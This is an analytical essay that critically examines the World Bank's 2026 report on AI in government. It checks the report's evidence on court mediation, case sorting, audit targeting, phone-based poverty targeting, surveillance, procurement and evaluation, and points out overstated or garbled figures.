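Four of the seven researchers behind SMaRT worked at the World Bank, which also supported the development of Cadaster. One of the four, Anja Sautmann, also co-wrote the Kano study. Another, Manuel Ramos-Maqueda, co-wrote a WDR background paper on how governments use AI, according to the World Bank's list. The researchers openly acknowledge the overload and the smaller gains, so the exaggeration came later.

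According to Lu's slides, the coming trial will compare the algorithm with a simple, fair rule, and officers will see the same screen whichever is used. The researchers will randomise groups of courts that share mediators, because an assignment in one court affects which mediators are free in the others. The test is demanding and fair, but it won't show how much better either rule is than choosing by hand.

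The trial should also examine the terms of the settlements. A mediator can raise the settlement rate by pressing a widow to give up part of her inheritance, and the algorithm would then assign that mediator more cases. A survey of a sample of parties a few months later would reveal this by asking whether they felt pressured and whether the other side had kept the agreement.

### Predictions for the parties

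A field experiment in Mexico provides stronger evidence that predictions can settle disputes. In *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff gave personalised predictions of the outcome to parties in ongoing cases at the country's largest labour court. The predictions doubled settlement rates and shortened the average case, but only when the worker was there to receive them.

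One likely explanation is that lawyers did not pass the information on, or had their own reasons to continue the case. If so, a court that buys prediction software and sends the results only to lawyers may not benefit from it. The experiment is better evidence than the Kenyan simulation because it measured what happened in real cases, but it covered only one court and one kind of dispute. Intervening before workers had contacted a lawyer also led to more settlements without a lawsuit.

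### Sorting appeals in Brazil

Brazil's Supreme Court uses AI to sort documents. Since a constitutional amendment in 2004, the court has accepted a constitutional appeal only if it raises an issue that matters beyond the parties, a requirement called general repercussion. Each such issue is known as a theme, and once the court has decided it, the same answer applies to similar appeals. Staff must work out which theme, if any, each new appeal belongs to.

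In 2018 the court commissioned the University of Brasília to develop VICTOR for this task. The software first identifies the important documents in a file, such as the lower court's judgment and the appeal itself. It then predicts which theme the appeal belongs to. The university's researchers built a dataset of about 45,000 appeals and 4.6 million pages. According to Coelho's 2025 dissertation on VICTOR, they concentrated at first on the most common themes. Brazilian courts use different electronic systems, so the files arrived in many formats and the team had to design software to extract the text.

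*Victor* (Ferari and Becker, 2020) discusses the best-known claim about the system, that it cut the initial analysis of a case from 40 minutes to a few seconds. Another early account gives the human time as 30 minutes. IRCAI, a Slovenian research centre under UNESCO's auspices, reports that the machine takes about five seconds and that court officials validate the themes it suggests. The comparison leaves out the time officials spend on validation. If that took 10 minutes per appeal (an invented figure), the system would save about 30 minutes rather than nearly 40, which is still a large saving for a busy court.

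Speed also doesn't show whether VICTOR's suggestions are good. An appeal assigned the wrong theme could be decided on a legal question it didn't raise. The court could learn more by having staff classify a random sample of appeals without seeing VICTOR's suggestions, then counting how often the two disagree.

VICTOR is no longer the court's most ambitious tool. Macedo describes a move from predictive systems (VICTOR, VitórIA and RAFA 2030) to MARIA, a generative tool for drafting judicial texts. Both IRCAI and Coelho describe VICTOR as supporting decisions that people make. It therefore seems to be one of several aids in use today, and a time saving from 2020 is weak evidence of how much staff rely on it now.

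Mistakes may be harder to find in MARIA's output than in VICTOR's. VICTOR chooses from a fixed list, so an official can compare the suggested theme with the appeal. A drafting tool such as MARIA can misstate a fact in a fluent paragraph, and an official may have to read the whole file to find the mistake, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

### Transcription and translation in India

Indian trial courts often record what witnesses say by hand or through a typist, which slows down hearings. Adalat AI, a non-profit, offers speech recognition software for this purpose. The High Court of Kerala instructed the state's trial courts to use it for witness testimony from November 2025. The instruction shows that judges want such a tool, but it does not show whether cases end sooner.

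If transcription software gets 95 per cent of words right, a 3,000-word witness statement will have 150 mistakes. Most will be harmless, but a missing "not" can reverse the meaning of the testimony. The witness and the lawyers should therefore check the text before anyone signs it, and an evaluation of the software should include the cost of their time.

Kerala's courts would be a good place for an independent trial. Researchers could randomise the order in which courtrooms get a new version of the software, then compare the number of witnesses heard per day, the number of adjournments and the length of cases. Faster transcription would do little to speed up cases held up by an absent witness or lawyer.

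Translation could help more people, because many litigants can't read the language of the court's judgments. India's Supreme Court has used the translation tool SUVAS since 2019, but treats the English version of a judgment as authoritative. In chapter 5, the World Bank team also cites BHASHINI, an Indian initiative that offers more than 350 open AI models for speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis in 22 languages.

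Many ordinary words have special meanings in law. "Leave granted" means that an appeal may go ahead, but a general translation model could easily translate it as permission to take a holiday. The Indian Supreme Court's approach is sensible, since a rough translation is much better than none for a litigant who wants to know what happened, as long as nobody enforces the translation. Translated testimony needs more care because the judge may rely on it.

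### Objections to AI in judging

Generative models sometimes invent legal cases. In January 2025 a High Court judge in the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal looked up nine cases that lawyers had cited and found that only two existed. Such errors are easy to catch in a court with a good database and time to use it, but courts that have neither are more likely to miss them and also have the strongest reason to want help. Requiring lawyers to attach every judgment they cite would shift the work of finding them to the people who chose to use the tool.

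This objection doesn't apply to Cadaster or VICTOR, which select from lists of real mediators and real themes, though concerns about bias do. SMaRT's developers did not use mediators' personal characteristics, partly for ethical reasons and partly because these didn't predict skill. But leaving out a mediator's sex does not make the outcome neutral. If some parties are less willing to settle when the mediator is a woman, her settlement rate will fall, and the software will estimate that she is less effective and assign her fewer cases.

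Manual assignment can be just as unfair, and the unfairness is harder to detect. Kenyan officers gave some mediators many cases and others none, and nobody could see the pattern until the records were digital. The judiciary could guarantee every mediator a minimum number of cases and publish the distribution by sex and region. Both measures would be inexpensive, but the guarantee would slightly reduce the number of settlements if the estimates are right.

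The hardest objection is that nobody can properly review some decisions made with AI. In chapter 5, the World Bank team notes that people often have a legal right to know why an authority decided against them, yet even developers may be unable to explain an AI tool's output. It can also be unclear whether the developer, the seller, the agency or the official who followed the suggestion is responsible. Retraining a model may also change its results even though the law has not changed.

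How much this matters depends on the task. A court officer approves the choice of mediator, and a party who gets an unsuitable one can still refuse to settle and go to trial. Losing a case because of an AI-written draft is much worse. Courts therefore have good reason to allow AI for scheduling and transcription long before they give it any role in verdicts.

Colombia's Constitutional Court set a similar limit in August 2024, in judgment T-323. A judge in Cartagena had asked ChatGPT about an autistic child's exemption from medical fees and included the answers in the ruling. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had not left the decision to the software. But it held that AI cannot replace human judgement, and that judges who use it must say so and check its output. It also told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which the council did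 that December.

Other developing countries have since adopted similar rules. Brazil's National Council of Justice requires human supervision of AI under its Resolution 615 of 2025. In India, Kerala's High Court issued a policy in July 2025 that bars the state's trial judges from using AI tools to reach findings or decide cases.

Such rules are harder to enforce than to write, because a judge who signs an AI draft without reading it has still formally made the decision, and so has a Kenyan officer who accepts every suggested mediator. Digital platforms at least make this behaviour visible. Cadaster could record how often officers reject a suggestion, and the judiciary could occasionally insert an obviously unsuitable suggestion to check whether officers notice.

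## Whether AI makes government work better

"Better governance" can mean at least three things. A government may deliver more services, such as eye examinations or weather forecasts. It may spend public money better, for example by sending cash to the people who need it most. Or it may become more accountable, so that officials who steal or make serious mistakes are more likely to face consequences. These improvements don't always go together, since a police state could vaccinate every child and still give parents no way to remove a corrupt minister.

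According to AFP's story on the launch, published by Asharq Al-Awsat, the World Bank called on developing countries to use AI for "better governance outcomes". The story's two examples are diabetes screening in Bangladesh and weather forecasts in India. Both are services, and neither shows that a government spent money more wisely or became more accountable to its citizens.

The WDR does make the broader claim in its Overview, which says that AI can make many back-office functions "far more efficient" and that it "can improve transparency and accountability". Chapter 6, on politics, is more conditional. It says that AI may strengthen either accountability or surveillance, depending on a country's institutions and on who has the technical skills.

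### Monsoon forecasts in Telangana

Gill writes in the foreword that AI weather forecasts saved small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana as much as $560 each. The evidence comes from a trial by Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024), reported in *The value of forecasts*. They randomly assigned 250 villages to get a forecast of when the monsoon would begin, insurance, or neither. According to NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*, the monsoon brings 80 per cent of Telangana's rain and the average landholding is one hectare.

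The forecast's effect on farmers depended on what they had expected. Burlig and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that farmers who received a worse forecast than they had expected planted less land and cut some of their spending. According to the World Bank's Overview, some farmers raised their spending by up to a third, while others made "net savings" of up to $560.

The $560 is therefore the top figure for some of the farmers, probably those who got bad news, and not the average benefit of a forecast. The term is also ambiguous, since it could mean a household's savings minus its debts or money that the farmer did not spend. AFP assumed the second meaning when it reported that the forecasts reduced farmers' costs, and it left out the farmers who spent more. Those farmers may have gained just as much, because a good forecast also helps them decide when to invest.

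There is no sign that machine learning produced the forecast. Burlig and colleagues write that it came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, and neither the title nor the abstract of their paper mentions AI. The World Bank team calls the forecasts "AI-generated" in the Overview, under a heading about turning government data into useful information. In chapter 5, the team writes more carefully that "simply giving farmers access to monsoon forecasts" brought benefits more than half those of large irrigation schemes.

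The trial is still relevant to AI because farmers respond to what a forecast predicts, not how it was made. An AI forecast that was equally accurate and arrived equally early should be worth as much, though those conditions are demanding. In slides from August 2024, Burlig and colleagues describe the Potsdam forecast as available about 40 days ahead and correct in each of the previous ten years. Ten years is a short record, since a forecast that was right three years in four would still have about a 6 per cent chance of being right ten times in a row. The older forecast of the monsoon's start came about 14 days ahead and was useful only for Kerala, further south.

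AI's main contribution may be to bring good forecasts to places that have none. Training a weather model takes a lot of computing power, but the World Bank team notes that running one may take only a laptop. Google's Flood Hub gives 80 countries free river forecasts without needing long records from river gauges. AI forecasts are therefore worth trying in poor countries with few weather stations, although their value to farmers needs to be tested separately.

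### Choosing which municipalities to audit

In 2003, Brazil's federal audit agency began choosing municipalities by lottery, 50 to 60 at a time. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a couple of weeks to check how the local government had used federal money, and published their findings. A lottery is fair, but it sends many auditors to places where there is little to find.

Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, tested whether a model could choose better. Their method, which they set out in detail in a 2021 version of the paper, works as follows:

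1. The researchers take past audits and label a municipality corrupt if the auditors found serious irregularities, such as fraud, illegal procurement or inflated invoices.
2. They match each label with the municipality's budget for the years that the auditors examined. The budgets contain 797 items of revenue, spending, assets and debts.
3. A program builds a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the budget, such as whether property tax per person exceeds a certain amount. It then adds more trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. The finished models have about 71 trees on average.
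4. The researchers test the model on audited cases that they left out of the training.
5. The model gives all 5,563 municipalities a risk score, including those that nobody has audited.
6. The agency audits the municipalities with the highest scores.

The model classified 72 per cent of the test cases correctly, compared with 58 per cent for a rule that calls every municipality honest. That sounds like a modest improvement, but the agency only needs the model to be right about the top of the list. The agency audited about 203 municipalities a year. Ash and colleagues simulated three ways of choosing them, and multiplying their detection rates by 203 gives the middle row:

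| | Lottery | Highest scores | Highest scores within each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that find serious corruption | 46.6% | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Corrupt municipalities found in 203 audits | 95 | 174 | 170 |
| Yearly chance of an audit for a corrupt municipality | 3.6% | 6.7% | 6.6% |

In their text, the researchers give the second figure in the middle row as about 168, which is still 77 per cent more than the lottery finds. The agency could also find the usual 95 corrupt municipalities with only 111 audits. Auditing the places with the lowest scores would find corruption only 3 per cent of the time.

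All these gains are predictions. The researchers could check them against real audits because the lottery had already sent auditors to some of the high-scoring municipalities, but the agency did not use the model to choose which places to audit. The World Bank blurs this in the Overview, saying that AI models in Brazil predict corruption risk, "allowing federal oversight bodies to focus their audits", but it states in chapter 5 that nobody has yet used this approach for enforcement.

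However, Brazil has used some kind of risk score to choose some of its audits since 2016, as Ash and colleagues mention in a footnote. If the agency also ran lottery audits in those years, it could measure the actual gain from the risk score by comparing how often the two kinds of audit found serious corruption.

The real gain from the model would probably be smaller than predicted. The prediction compares the model with a lottery, and experienced auditors might also do better than chance without any software. In the main test, the researchers held out cases at random instead of the most recent years, so the test doesn't show how well a model trained on old audits would predict new corruption. Mayors would also adapt by moving stolen money to budget items that the model ignores, which is why Ash and colleagues treat their results as a likely upper limit.

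They suggest keeping some random audits, so that a mayor with a low score could still be audited and the agency would have fresh examples for retraining. If auditors visited only high-scoring places, the model could never learn to detect a new kind of fraud in the others.

A more basic problem is that the model is trained on what auditors find and how researchers classify it. In the data that Ash and colleagues mainly use, 42 per cent of cases count as corrupt. A second team, which coded a mostly overlapping set of audits, found 24 per cent. A broader definition that includes mismanagement gives 76 per cent. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) reports similar disagreement. Its index, computed automatically from the text of the audit reports, explains more than 70 per cent of the variation in experts' ratings where the experts agreed most, but only about 30 per cent of the variation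 in the audit agency's own classification of severe irregularities. Other governments would have to decide what counts as corruption before training a model, and many have no comparable archive of random audits to train it on.

Risk scores could also make audits look partisan, because auditors using unadjusted scores would visit municipalities run by some parties more often than others. Ash and colleagues solve this by ranking each party's municipalities separately and auditing the same share of each, which lowers the detection rate by only two percentage points. That reduction seems well worth accepting, because a government that wanted to harass opposition mayors could disguise this much more easily with a secret risk score than with a public lottery.

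Even perfect targeting would leave most corrupt mayors unaudited. If the chance of an audit is 6.7 per cent a year and each year is independent, a corrupt municipality has about a 24 per cent chance of at least one audit during a mayor's four-year term, up from 14 per cent with the lottery. The agency would need more auditors to raise that chance much further.

The World Bank team also warns that accurate predictions have had limited effect where enforcement is weak, citing software that detects fictitious firms and illegal deforestation. AI has produced gains where officials can easily act on an alert. French tax officials used it to find undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs and recovered about €10 million. After they extended the system to the whole country and to other buildings, it brought in €40 million in two years, more than its estimated cost. An official can check a photograph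 and send a bill, but must investigate further when a municipal budget looks suspicious.

The team's best example of improved allocation in a poorer country is from Sierra Leone, where a machine-learning tool for distributing medicines increased access to essential drugs by 19 per cent. This is more useful evidence for a health ministry than the simulated results from Brazil or from Kenya's mediation algorithm, because it concerns supplies that reached clinics.

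### Finding poor households from phone records

Governments that give cash to poor people first have to find them. Many poor people work informally and have no payslip to check. In a proxy means test, officials visit each household, record what it owns and use a simple formula to estimate how much it consumes. This is slow and expensive. Phone companies hold records of when and how people use their phones, and software might be able to infer poverty from those records without a visit.

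Emily Aiken and four colleagues compared the two methods in Bangladesh in a 2025 study, which the World Bank team describes in chapter 5. The government and the non-profit GiveDirectly wanted to reach the poorest 21 per cent of 106,000 households. The researchers surveyed 5,000 households to measure what they actually consumed. They used these results to train two models, one based on what a household owned and the other on more than 1,500 features of its phone use. The last column applies the success rates to the roughly 22,300 poor households:

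| Method | Share of poor households found | Poor households found |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21% | 4,700 |
| Phone records | 32% | 7,100 |
| Survey of belongings | 52% | 11,600 |

The phone method missed 68 per cent of poor households, and 68 per cent of the money would have gone to people who did not qualify. Phone use was only weakly related to poverty in this population. The researchers could not link 6 per cent of households to any phone records, and if all these households were poor, they would make up 29 per cent of the poor. Only 45 per cent of households considered the phone method fair.

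The survey was far from good either, since it missed almost half of the poor. It was also much more expensive, and Aiken and colleagues argue that a programme could give the money it saves on surveys to poor people instead. How much this matters depends on the survey's share of the budget. If the share is s and phone records are free, the two methods deliver the same amount of money to poor households when

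0.52 × (1 − s) = 0.32

which gives s = 0.38. The survey is therefore the better choice unless it takes up more than 38 per cent of the budget. With payments to 21 per cent of households, this happens when visiting one household costs more than about 13 per cent of a payment. If a visit cost $5 (an invented figure), phone records would be better for payments below about $38 and the survey for larger ones.

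The World Bank team concludes that phone-based targeting needs to become more accurate before governments use it instead of other methods. That is right for a regular programme with substantial payments, but less clear for a small emergency payment, when there may be no time for a survey.

Togo faced such an emergency during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its Novissi programme used phone records and satellite images to score every mobile subscriber in the country, then sent money to the phones of those it predicted to be poorest. The team writes that this reduced the number of poor people missed by "421 percent". Nothing can fall by more than 100 per cent, so the figure is probably 4–21 per cent with the dash missing. Togo's result doesn't contradict the one from Bangladesh, because the alternative in Togo was to choose people by where they lived, which is cruder than a survey of each household.

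### Alerts about suspicious tenders in Ukraine

The WDR's main example of AI making a government more accountable is DOZORRO, which the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International Ukraine runs. DOZORRO uses machine learning to flag irregularities in the records of ProZorro, the public electronic system through which Ukrainian agencies buy goods and services. It also passes complaints from citizens and civil society groups to regulators and law enforcement. Its staff work outside the government, so officials cannot simply shut it down when it embarrasses them.

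Much less is known about the results. In chapter 6, the World Bank team writes that since 2017 DOZORRO has reviewed thousands of risky tenders and "helped save Ukraine billions of dollars in public funds". The number of reviews measures activity, and the team gives no calculation for the savings. If DOZORRO had reviewed 10,000 tenders and saved $2 billion, the average saving would be $200,000 per tender, which is possible for large contracts but high for an average.

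Some of the billions in savings may come from ProZorro itself, since publishing tenders online can attract more bidders even without alerts. The savings may also include the full value of cancelled tenders, although an agency that cancels a tender for ambulances still needs to buy them. Part of DOZORRO's work is handling complaints, which citizens could make without machine learning. It would be more informative to know what share of alerts investigators confirmed and how many contracts officials then changed or cancelled.

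Voters don't always punish politicians when they learn of wrongdoing or poor performance. Earlier research cited by Ash and colleagues found that Brazilian mayors lost votes when audits revealed scandals. But when researchers in Mexico told voters that their area had done relatively badly in the COVID-19 pandemic, support for incumbents rose. Adding a short message against polarisation reversed this effect. Better information from AI may therefore help voters hold politicians to account in one country and weaken accountability in another.

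### Governments that watch their citizens

A serious objection to using AI to improve government is that it strengthens any state that uses it. Phone records that help a ministry find poor families could also help the police find everyone who attended a protest. Monitoring crowds and messages used to take large numbers of officers. With facial recognition and text-analysis software it takes far fewer, so a government that could once watch a few hundred opponents may be able to watch millions of people.

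Beraja and colleagues (2023), whom the World Bank team cites in chapter 6, found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance technology such as facial recognition, especially after political unrest. Once they have it, they see less unrest. Governments that buy cameras after protests may also hire more police and arrest more people, which could explain some of the decline. But the timing of the purchases is strong evidence that some governments want the technology for political control as well as to fight crime.

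At least 75 countries were using AI for surveillance by 2019, according to a Carnegie Endowment count that the World Bank team cites. The count includes legitimate police work, so it doesn't show how many governments abused the technology. The team expects the number to be higher now.

Governments can also put a system to a new use after people have accepted it for another. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Israel used phone tracking developed for counterterrorism to trace people who might have caught the virus. Opponents could challenge this in court. In a country without independent courts, the government could give a phone database built for cash payments to the security services with no public discussion.

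A government can harm people through automated systems without intending to. Between 2015 and 2019, an automated system at the Dutch tax authority wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud, many of them from migrant backgrounds. Some lost their jobs or went bankrupt. A parliamentary inquiry and public anger led the government to resign in 2021. The failure lasted for years despite a free press and a strong parliament, and a similar one could last much longer in a country without them.

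The objection applies to some tools much more than others. A flood forecast gives a government hardly any power over its citizens. DOZORRO gives outsiders more power over officials. Risk-based audits give the central government more power over mayors, which is dangerous mainly if that government can choose its targets in secret. Phone-based targeting and facial recognition need the most caution because they collect information about ordinary people, who may never learn that they are in the system.

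The World Bank team's answer relies partly on public trust. In the press statement Asharq Al-Awsat quotes, the World Bank argues that better services will strengthen trust, but that trust would be hard to recover after biased decisions or a loss of privacy. People need to trust a new service before they will use it, but their trust doesn't protect them. Among the low- and middle-income countries in the survey the team cites, concern about AI was lowest in Nigeria and India. This could mean that governments there have used AI well, or that people have not yet heard about the risks.

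The World Bank team's general advice on regulation is to start with voluntary standards and existing laws. That is reasonable when a company sells a hospital a faulty product, but it is much weaker against surveillance. A company's voluntary standards do not bind the ministry that buys its cameras, and existing laws help only if courts will enforce them against the state. The team writes in chapter 6 that many low- and middle-income countries have a weak rule of law and few limits on executive power, so its advice would work least well in the countries where surveillance is most dangerous.

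Two of the team's other suggestions are more promising. In chapter 5, the team proposes that governments publicly rule out certain uses of AI. A country that pays people based on their phone records could by law bar the police from accessing the data and require officials to delete it after the payments. In chapter 6, the team points to the lack of international rules on exporting surveillance technology. Such rules would not depend on the importing government's goodwill, but the countries that sell the technology would have to agree to lose some sales.

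## How governments choose, buy and test the tools

A tool that did well in a trial helps nobody outside that trial until a government chooses it, tries it out, pays for it, checks that it works and extends it to the rest of the country. It can fail at any of these steps for reasons that have little to do with the software.

### Choosing a tool

Officials looking for evidence will not find much. Anja Sautmann and Jonas Weinert counted what exists for *Artificial Intelligence Interventions to Support Frontline Healthcare Workers in Low-Resource Settings*, which the World Bank lists among the WDR's background papers. In March 2026 they used GPT-5 to help screen more than 280,000 papers, then narrowed down the results:

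| Studies of health interventions that use AI | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 9,762 |
| The tool supports frontline health workers | About 2,150 |
| Researchers also tested it in practice | Fewer than 400 |
| They did so with real patients and workers in low-resource settings | 57 |
| They also measured its effect on health, quality of care or costs | 17 |

The World Bank team's chart heading gives the 17 studies in the last row as 0.2 per cent of the total. A low percentage is unsurprising, since most researchers in this field never set out to test a tool in a poor country. The count matters more to a ministry, because 17 studies spread over triage, prevention, screening and primary care can cover only a fraction of the products on sale. GPT-5 may have overlooked some papers, but if it missed one relevant study in ten, the true number would still be only 19.

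The count covers only frontline health care, and it ended before the Penda trial came out in June and the Tanzanian eye-screening trial in October. It includes studies regardless of their results, so some of the 17 may show that a tool made no difference. A tool can also have useful evidence without appearing in any of them. The WHO endorsed X-ray software for tuberculosis based on its accuracy, which the last row leaves out.

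Accuracy, which sellers like to advertise, may be a poor basis for choosing a tool. In *AI for Health*, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation outside the Bank, reports that the modelled value of many diagnostic tools comes mainly from seeing more patients, not from catching a larger share of cases. Likewise, the whole gain in the Rangpur eye-screening trial came from saving specialists' time. Rethink Priorities also warns that saved time often does little for health unless a clinic is very short of capacity. A ministry should therefore find out where patients are waiting before it compares products.

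A government may find that it doesn't need AI. The World Bank team warns that adding AI to a badly designed process only automates the inefficiency. In Kenya's courts, a digital platform seems to have sped up the assignment of mediators before an algorithm was introduced.

If AI does suit the problem, the team advises each agency to match its plans to its readiness:

| Agency | Adopt existing tools | Adapt tools | Build new ones |
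|---|---|---|---|
| Early: partly on paper, weak oversight | Start here | Targeted pilots | Not recommended |
| Connected: established digital records, some oversight | Feasible | Start here | Rarely |
| Advanced: agencies share well-managed data | Feasible | Default for many valuable uses | Selectively |

Readiness varies within a government. A tax authority may have good digital records in a country where primary care clinics still use paper.

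The table is hard to reconcile with Gill's advice in the foreword to prefer predictive AI at the back end. Governments usually have to customise such tools and supply them with good records, so the tools belong in the "adapt" column. An agency that still works partly on paper should only run targeted pilots of tools in that column. In the poorest countries, tax authorities could probably follow Gill's advice much sooner than health ministries.

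A government may skip a stage for political reasons, because a national language model attracts more attention than tidy records do. SEA-LION, Singapore's government-backed programme for Southeast Asian languages, first aimed to train models from scratch. Its developers switched to customising open models when better ones appeared. A poorer country could start by customising open models, which is cheaper.

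### What officials say is stopping them

The World Bank sent a survey about AI to the governments of 129 economies, and 60 completed at least one part. Most of the published results come from 57 digital agencies or ministries, 24 of them in low- and lower-middle-income economies.

For services that deal directly with the public, the main obstacles were a lack of skills among citizens and frontline workers, limited internet access and poor support for local languages. More than three-quarters of the 24 poorer governments named local languages as an important barrier. In back offices, the most common obstacle was data quality and availability. Low- and middle-income governments also often named shortages of money and skilled staff.

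More than half of the governments did not answer at all. An agency with few staff is probably less likely to fill in a long questionnaire, so the results may understate the obstacles in the least prepared countries. But a government that hopes for a World Bank loan might exaggerate them. Only 12 of about 25 low-income countries answered the main part. Even if all 12 had named the same obstacle, the true share of low-income countries facing it could be anywhere from 48 to 100 per cent.

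Who answered also matters, because a digital agency may notice a lack of skills among nurses sooner than a fault in the software it gives them.

Part of the data obstacle is getting cheaper to remove. In a study the World Bank team cites, generative AI digitised large printed tables for about a fiftieth of the cost of outsourcing the work. The share of tables with structural errors, such as a misplaced column, fell from 61.4 to 0.35 per cent. But a correctly structured table can still contain wrong numbers, and no software can recover births or land sales that nobody registered.

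### What governments have bought

The finding that 88.7 per cent of government AI systems serve internal functions comes from 15,760 contracts. The sample sizes in the notes to chapter 5 give this breakdown:

| Countries | Back-end contracts | Front-end contracts | Back-end share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 338 | 36 | 90.4% |
| Lower-middle-income | 1,302 | 149 | 89.7% |
| Upper-middle-income | 1,190 | 146 | 89.1% |
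| High-income | 11,156 | 1,443 | 88.5% |
| All | 13,986 | 1,774 | 88.7% |

Four in five of the contracts come from high-income countries. Low-income countries account for only 36 front-end contracts, far too few to show which kinds of tool suit their clinics or schools.

Counting contracts may also understate the importance of front-end AI, because a chatbot for five million citizens counts the same as a forecasting program for three analysts.

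The contracts leave out free tools, which may be common. In a survey of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries, 44 per cent had used AI in their work, but only 9 per cent had received guidance on it. None of the low-income governments in the World Bank's survey gave its civil servants official access to generative AI. Any civil servants in those countries who use it are probably relying on free chatbots or their own subscriptions. The share of contracts that involve generative AI, 7.6 per cent, is therefore a poor measure of how much governments use it.

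Some of the contracts may not involve AI. Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026*, report that the language models DeepSeek and Gemini identified 17,865 (0.3 per cent) of the 6.1 million contracts as AI contracts, although according to the notes in chapter 5, GPT-5 did the classification. Because so few contracts were labelled as AI, even a small error rate could account for many of them. If the models had mislabelled one ordinary contract in a thousand, about 6,100 of the 17,865 would be mistakes. Nayyar and colleagues also warn that rerunning the models may not give exactly the same result.

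Even so, back-end contracts probably outnumber front-end ones by a wide margin. This reflects how governments spend, but the contracts contain no evidence that the systems worked. The 88.7 per cent figure therefore does little to support the view that back-end tools are the better investment.

### From a free pilot to a contract

Companies often offer ministries a free or cheap pilot, and donors sometimes pay for one. During the pilot, staff make the software more useful by correcting its mistakes, adjusting its settings and building up a record of past cases. If the company keeps this material, a competitor has to start from nothing. The World Bank team warns that the vendor "has been chosen in all but name" by the time a ministry signs a formal contract.

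This dependence has a price. A supplier can charge more than its competitors until the ministry would save money by leaving. The most it can add per user each year is

S ÷ (N × T)

where S is the cost of switching, N the number of users and T the length of the next contract in years. Suppose a ministry has 200,000 users and is about to sign for three years (the figures are invented). If switching would cost $400,000, the supplier can add 67 cents. If the ministry can take its records and settings with it and switching costs only $100,000, the supplier can add 17 cents. The right to take this material is worth up to $300,000 over the contract, even if the ministry never leaves.

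The team therefore recommends contracts that give the government ownership of its records and settings in a portable format. The contracts should also avoid exclusivity, protect against price rises and allow a new tender. Including these terms in the pilot agreement makes sense because the ministry can still walk away easily at that stage.

A small country buying AI on its own may be unable to insist on its terms. The World Bank team suggests that governments buy AI together, as many buy vaccines through the alliance Gavi. Joint buying looks promising for tuberculosis software, which many countries can use with little change, but less so for a legal chatbot that has to fit one country's languages and laws.

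The team also recommends performance-based contracts, which tie the vendor's payment to results. Their value depends on which result they reward. In the Turkish tutoring trial, for example, a ministry that paid for each practice problem solved would have rewarded the ordinary chatbot, even though it lowered test scores. Ministries should instead base payment on a test that pupils take without the software and that someone other than the vendor runs.

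Vendors will also want more money if their payment depends on things they can't control, such as whether a patient can afford the bus to the hospital. One compromise is to base payment on what vendors can influence, such as the share of usable photographs and the time patients wait for a result, and to measure the effect on health in a separate study.

Somebody in the ministry has to write and enforce these terms. The World Bank team thinks an agency that adopts existing tools mainly lacks product managers and doesn't need people who can build models. Product managers turn users' needs into requirements and check suppliers' claims.

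### Paying for the same system twice

Governments often budget for software as they would for a bridge, with a large sum to build it and a small one for upkeep. In Box 8.3, which draws on Jennifer Pahlka's writing about government technology, the World Bank team describes how this becomes a trap:

1. Officials list everything the system should do, and a large team of contractors builds it.
2. Users hardly get to try it before the contractors hand it over.
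3. The contractors leave, taking their knowledge with them, and the maintenance budget is too small.
4. The system deteriorates until the government pays for a replacement, at a higher price than before.

The trap is worse with AI because much of the cost comes after launch, as models become outdated, the data they work on change, and security flaws accumulate. The team instead proposes a small permanent staff with a steady budget to own the system, improve it continually and hire vendors on smaller contracts.

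Suppose a ministry buys a system for $3 million in the first year, then replaces it for $4 million in the fourth and $5 million in the seventh. With $200,000 of upkeep in each of the other five years, it spends $13 million over eight years. A permanent team with a budget of $1 million a year would cost $8 million over the same period, and would still be cheaper with a budget of up to about $1.6 million a year.

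These figures are invented, and the evidence in the box is not much firmer. Its chart of the two approaches shows costs rising but gives no amounts. The team also reports that most government technology could deliver 85 per cent of the required functions for 10 per cent of the usual cost, but its source is an observation by experienced practitioners. The evidence that large projects are risky is stronger. Studies the team cites found that about one in six information technology projects overran its budget by around 200 per cent, costing about three times as much as planned.

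Aid can make the trap harder to avoid, because a donor's project usually ends on a fixed date and the government then has to find the money to pay a permanent team itself.

### Testing a tool that keeps changing

About 80 per cent of the poorer governments in the survey had no means of evaluating AI or only basic ones, such as counting users. For agencies starting from this position, the World Bank team sets out four steps in Spotlight 6, its short chapter on evaluation:

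1. Decide what the tool should achieve and how well it must perform, taking into account how well the agency does the task now.
2. Test the tool on local data.
3. Monitor whether people use it, and whether they follow its advice.
4. Compare what happens to people with and without it, including people it was not meant for, and work out the cost of any improvement.

The order saves money, since a tool that fails on local data doesn't need an expensive trial.

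In the step 1 comparison, the error rate of phone records in Bangladesh is 20 percentage points higher than that of the household survey (68 per cent against 48), which amounts to 42 per cent more errors. The team describes it as about 20 per cent higher.

An agency has to repeat step 2 for as long as it uses the tool. Performance can fall when a clinic buys a new camera or starts to see different patients, and the vendor may replace the model. Training a language model further can also weaken its built-in protections against harmful answers.

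The team suggests that people regularly check a random sample of cases. This works well for finding false alarms but badly for finding missed cases of a rare disease. In the example from the section on clinics, software cleared 7,435 of 10,000 people, and 10 of those cleared had tuberculosis. Rechecking a random 500 of the people cleared would find, on average, less than one missed case. The agency would probably not notice if the software began to miss twice as many.

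It would be cheaper for a ministry to keep a set of local cases with known answers and test each new version on them. With 200 X-rays from patients with confirmed tuberculosis, it could estimate a version's sensitivity to within about four percentage points in an afternoon. The contract would have to let the ministry run this test before any update takes effect. The vendor should not have the images, because it could tune the software to them. The ministry should replace some of the images every year so that the set reflects its current equipment and patients.

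Step 4 takes longer, and the model may change before it ends. Researchers can freeze the model and get a result for an old version, or let it change and record how each version performs. They also have to study places without the tool. The World Bank team notes that clinics with AI might attract better staff. If those staff came from neighbouring clinics, the trial would show a benefit that would disappear once every clinic had the tool.

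### A purchase in four stages

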